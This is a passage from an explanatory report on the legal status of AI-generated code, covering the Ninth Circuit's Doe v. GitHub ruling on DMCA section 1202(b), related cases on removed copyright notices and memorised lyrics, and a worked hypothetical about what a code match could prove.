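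An earlier trial showed one way the original code can reach the output. Hanmongkolchai asked for the fast inverse square root, a calculation made famous by the GPL-licensed source code of the game Quake III. GPT-4o mini wrote instructions that mentioned "a magic number" without giving it. StarCoder2 filled in the constant from Quake, 0x5F3759DF, which it must have learned in training. Its makers had tried to exclude copyleft code, but a constant this well known appears in many places. Comma, which has stricter training data, produced code that did not work.

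The instructions can also be too detailed. In one of the test problems, Gemini's comments for a password checker named a variable, listed the exact special characters and described the loop step by step. All three models then wrote almost the same function. If Gemini had been describing Mara's code, its comments could have passed on her names and the order of her steps to a model that had not been trained on her code. A reviewer would have to check the second model's training data and also check the instructions for copied expression.

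## Doe v. GitHub and the legal duty to attribute generated code

A group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2022 because Copilot could reproduce their code without their names and licences. In September 2026, a US appeals court rejected one of their main claims. It held that a tool that writes new code without a copyright notice has not removed a notice. The court did not decide whether such code infringes copyright, whether the training was lawful or whether the companies broke the licences.

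### What the programmers claimed

The plaintiffs published code in public GitHub repositories and are suing anonymously, as J. Doe 1 to 5. According to the appeals court's opinion, *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026), they allege that Copilot sometimes produces "identical copies" of code from its training data and leaves out the attribution, copyright notices and licence terms. They argue that this breaks their licences and section 1202(b) of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998.

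Section 1202(b) protects copyright management information (CMI), the names, notices and terms attached to a work. It forbids three things:

1. Intentionally removing or altering CMI.
2. Distributing CMI while knowing that somebody has removed or altered it without permission.
3. Distributing works or copies while knowing that somebody has removed or altered their CMI without permission.

The person must also know, or have reason to know, that this will help someone infringe copyright or hide an infringement.

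In Mara's case, Jonas is the most likely to have broken this rule, because he took code from a repository with her name and licence and posted it without them. He broke it only if he removed them on purpose and had reason to know that doing so would help others infringe. The answer Lin copied had no notice for her to remove. She would be liable for distributing the function only if she knew that somebody had removed one. How the rule applies to the model is less clear, because the model produced the function by predicting one token after another, not by deleting a notice from a file.

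The programmers sued under section 1202 rather than for ordinary copyright infringement. US authors normally have to register a work before suing for infringement, and the companies would probably have relied on fair use. Courts have generally not required registration for section 1202 claims, and the statute sets damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. In their 2022 complaint, the programmers assumed that each of Copilot's 1.2 million users had received one unlawful output. They counted three violations per user, for the missing name, notice and licence terms, which came to $9 billion at the minimum of $2,500 each.

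### How the district court came to require identical copies

Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of the claims in May 2023, including those for fraud and false designation of origin, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. He let the claims about removed copyright management information and broken licences continue. But he did not yet let the programmers seek damages, because other people had written the code in their examples of copying.

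The programmers then added examples of their own code. The public version of the next ruling, by the Northern District of California (2024), blacks out the code but keeps some of the descriptions. The programmers called one suggestion "a nearly verbatim reproduction of Doe 2's unique code". In another example, the prompt was the first section of Doe 5's code, which made copying more likely, as the prompts did in many of the researchers' tests. Judge Tigar accepted that three of the five programmers could now seek damages.

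The judge nevertheless dismissed the CMI claims because he read section 1202(b) as requiring "identicality". *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos* (Sinatra, 2024) explains that this means the work with the missing CMI must be identical to the original. The programmers had acknowledged that Copilot's output was more often a modification than a verbatim copy. In the judge's words, quoted in Skadden's *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI* (2024), they had "effectively pleaded themselves out" of the claims. He gave them another chance to amend the complaint but thought they were unlikely to fix the problem.

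Under a strict version of this rule, changing one variable name in Mara's function would defeat her claim. Type 2 and type 3 clones would be exempt, even though someone trying to hide copying is likely to produce them.

In June 2024, Judge Tigar dismissed the copyright management information (CMI) claims for good. The programmers had cited a study of memorisation, but he pointed out that the study found Copilot rarely produced memorised code in ordinary use. Most of the memorised code in the study came from prompts containing long excerpts that closely resembled the training data.

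Normally the programmers would have had to wait for the rest of the case to end before appealing the question of whether section 1202(b) imposes an identicality requirement. On 27 September 2024, however, the judge certified the question for an early appeal, one of the first on AI, according to Venable's *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in December to hear it.

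### What the Ninth Circuit decided

The court first considered standing, the rule that people who sue in a US federal court must show their own actual or likely injury. The defendants argued that the programmers had found no matching suggestions in ordinary use of Copilot. The court still found that the programmers had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. Courts generally treat a complaint's factual allegations as true at this stage, so the finding does not establish that Copilot copied anyone's code.

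The programmers lost because of how the court read "remove or alter". Judge Eric Miller wrote that, by the programmers' own account, Copilot and Codex create new works that never contained copyright management information (CMI). Leaving a notice out of a new work does not remove it from an existing copy. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*, quotes the court's refusal to turn "run-of-the-mill copyright-infringement claims into DMCA claims".

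This reasoning is least convincing for long verbatim output. If a model reproduced 200 lines of a file exactly and omitted only the notice, many programmers would call the result a copy with its notice missing. The court answers that the owner of those lines can sue for infringement whether or not the notice was removed.

The court required the programmers to allege that the defendants had removed or altered copyright management information (CMI) from copies of existing works. It therefore did not adopt the district court's rule that the copy must be identical. A complaint that a similar or derivative work lacks CMI, "without facts showing its removal or alteration, is insufficient", according to a passage quoted in *Doe v. Github* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association. CCIA adds that the court did not exempt works that are merely similar, and that similarity can still be circumstantial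 evidence of removal.

If a rival downloaded Mara's file, deleted her notice, renamed the variables and published the result, she could lose under the identicality rule because of the new names. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, evidence that the rival started from her file and deleted the notice would support her claim, and the similarity between the two files would be part of that evidence. If a model produced her function exactly, the match would be closer, but she would still need facts showing that somebody removed the notice.

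In its brief to the court, Authors Alliance (2025) took a middle position, arguing that section 1202(b) applies when people remove CMI while unlawfully reproducing exact copies or large excerpts, but not when they make a new adaptation.

### Removing notices before training

Someone could also remove notices earlier, while preparing files for training. The Ninth Circuit did not consider this "input" theory because the programmers had not properly raised it. Their complaint had not given enough notice of it, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*. The theory was forfeited only in this appeal, so other plaintiffs can still raise it.

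It fits the statute's wording better because the developer starts with existing copies. A company that deleted Mara's name and licence from her file before training would clearly have removed CMI. Developers do alter such information. StarCoder2's developers, for example, altered the names of Stack Overflow posters. Whether such a change is unlawful would also depend on what the developer knew and whether the change helped someone infringe copyright.

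A pending New York case relies on the input theory. The news publishers Raw Story and AlterNet allege that OpenAI removed authors' names, titles and copyright details from their articles before using them to train ChatGPT. A trial judge dismissed the suit in November 2024 because the publishers had not shown a concrete injury. On 4 December 2026, the Second Circuit revived it by two votes to one (Faisal, 2026, *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*). The court decided only that the publishers may sue, and the case now returns to the trial court.

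Proof that a developer removed notices may not be enough, because the removal must also be connected to an infringement. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by book authors, the Northern District of California found that Meta's copying was fair use on the evidence before it. Fair use is not infringement, so the claim that Meta had removed CMI also failed. If other courts follow this approach, the success of the input theory will often depend on whether the training was lawful.

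US courts have not settled that question. The Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, a legal research company that used material from its competitor Westlaw. But according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI. In *Beyond Infringement*, Bersh (2026) argues that courts should read section 1202 narrowly so that they decide the copyright question about generative AI on its merits. She also describes a growing split among district courts over how section 1202 applies to language models.

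### Reactions to the ruling

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had filed a brief supporting the companies' reading of section 1202. Writing for EFF in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) welcomed the ruling and described the lawsuit as an attempt to stretch a narrow provision into a new source of liability. CCIA, which had also filed a brief for the companies, argues that requiring CMI on every similar work would threaten ordinary programmers and online services as well as AI developers, but it accepts that AI-generated code can still lead to copyright or DMCA liability.

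Duane O'Brien, who heads the Open Source Initiative, told Vaughan-Nichols that the court had answered a narrow question and had not decided whether the companies honoured the developers' licences. He said that anyone who builds on open-source code, including AI companies, should keep its notices and attribution. Karen Sandler of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports and enforces copyleft licences, warned that it is "very easy to overread this decision" and noted that the court had accepted that generating code may infringe copyright.

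The EFF's concern about section 1202 is compatible with O'Brien's point about licences. A court can reject a general duty under section 1202 to attribute similar code and still enforce a licence's attribution terms when somebody copies protected code.

Anthropic cited the ruling the next day in a suit by music publishers, who accuse the company of removing copyright management information and copying 499 sets of lyrics. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026), the judge was due on 21 October to hear both sides' requests for a ruling without a trial.

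### Licence terms and Jacobsen v. Katzer

The programmers' two contract claims were not part of the appeal and remain in the district court. One alleges that the companies broke the open-source licences. The other concerns GitHub's policies. When the case began, these let the company store and analyse users' code but not sell it.

The most important US precedent on open-source licences is *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, in which the Federal Circuit treated the licence's terms as conditions, so ignoring them could infringe copyright. A licence can also contain separate promises. Breaking one does not end the permission to use the code, so the owner can sue only for breach of contract.

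The wording of a licence usually determines whether a term is a condition or only a promise. The MIT licence, for example, grants its rights "subject to the following conditions". If a licence gave unconditional permission and added that users promise to send the author a postcard, failing to send one would probably be only a breach of contract.

The difference matters most for software that people give away. Contract damages usually compensate for lost money, and Mara charged nothing for her function, so she might struggle to prove a loss. In an infringement case, she could ask a court to stop the distribution. The Federal Circuit recognised that releasing code under a free licence can bring programmers economic benefits, such as a better reputation or improvements that others make to their code.

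*Jacobsen* would help Mara only if the developer needed her permission to copy her function. If a court found that training on the function was fair use, the developer would not have needed the GPL's permission to copy it for training. Katzer's company admitted copying, whereas Mara would have to prove that the model's output came from her code. The *Doe* programmers are suing for breach of contract, so they have not yet used the infringement claim that *Jacobsen* allows.

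### Memorised lyrics in Munich

A German court has gone further on memorised works than the Ninth Circuit needed to. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, in its case against OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The judges compared the output with the original lyrics and concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex to match by chance.

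The court held that the models' parameters contained the lyrics and that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law. The exception for text and data mining did not apply, because it allows copying for analysis and the models had retained the lyrics themselves. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the output, not the users who wrote the prompts. In the music publishers' case, Anthropic argues that users are responsible for any lyrics its model produces.

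The Munich judgment was not final when the court issued it, and as a first-instance ruling it does not settle the law for Germany or the EU. It also concerned infringement, so it does not contradict the Ninth Circuit on removed notices. But the Ninth Circuit treated Copilot's suggestions as new works, while the Munich court's reasoning suggests that a model's parameters could contain a copy of Mara's function. If they do, the output looks more like a further copy, and a court might then ask what happened to her notice when the developer made the first copy.

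Applying the Munich court's reasoning to code would require similar evidence, and a short function is much more likely to match by chance than a full set of lyrics is.

### What a code match can prove in court

Suppose Mara sued over the function that Priya received. A match would help her with some legal questions much more than others.

| Legal question | What a match adds | What else she would need |
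|---|---|---|
| Does Mara have standing? | It shows that her own code is at risk | Evidence that the output has harmed her or is likely to |
| Did the model copy her function? | Strong evidence if the match is long and distinctive | Evidence that her file or a copy of it was in the corpus |
| Did it copy protected expression? | It shows which lines correspond | Filtration of ideas and standard elements, as in *Altai* |
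| Did somebody remove her notice? | Circumstantial evidence at most | Records of how the developer prepared the files |
| Did that person know it would help infringement? | Almost nothing | Messages, policies or other evidence of knowledge |
| Was the training fair use? | It may show that output can replace the original | Evidence about the purpose of the copying and harm to the market |
| Did somebody break the GPL? | It identifies the licence if it leads to her repository | Proof that the licence applied and that they had no other permission |

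As an outsider, Mara would find it especially hard to prove that the developer removed her notice. The training summaries that the EU and California require do not describe how individual files were handled. If the developer published its corpus, an auditor could compare the file hash of the stored copy with that of her original. A match would show that the notice inside the file was still there at that point, but it would not rule out the input theory, because the developer could have removed the notice later.

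A match can also change a user's legal position. If Copilot's log lists Mara's GPL repository and Priya ships the function anyway, she can't easily claim that she had no reason to suspect a licence problem.
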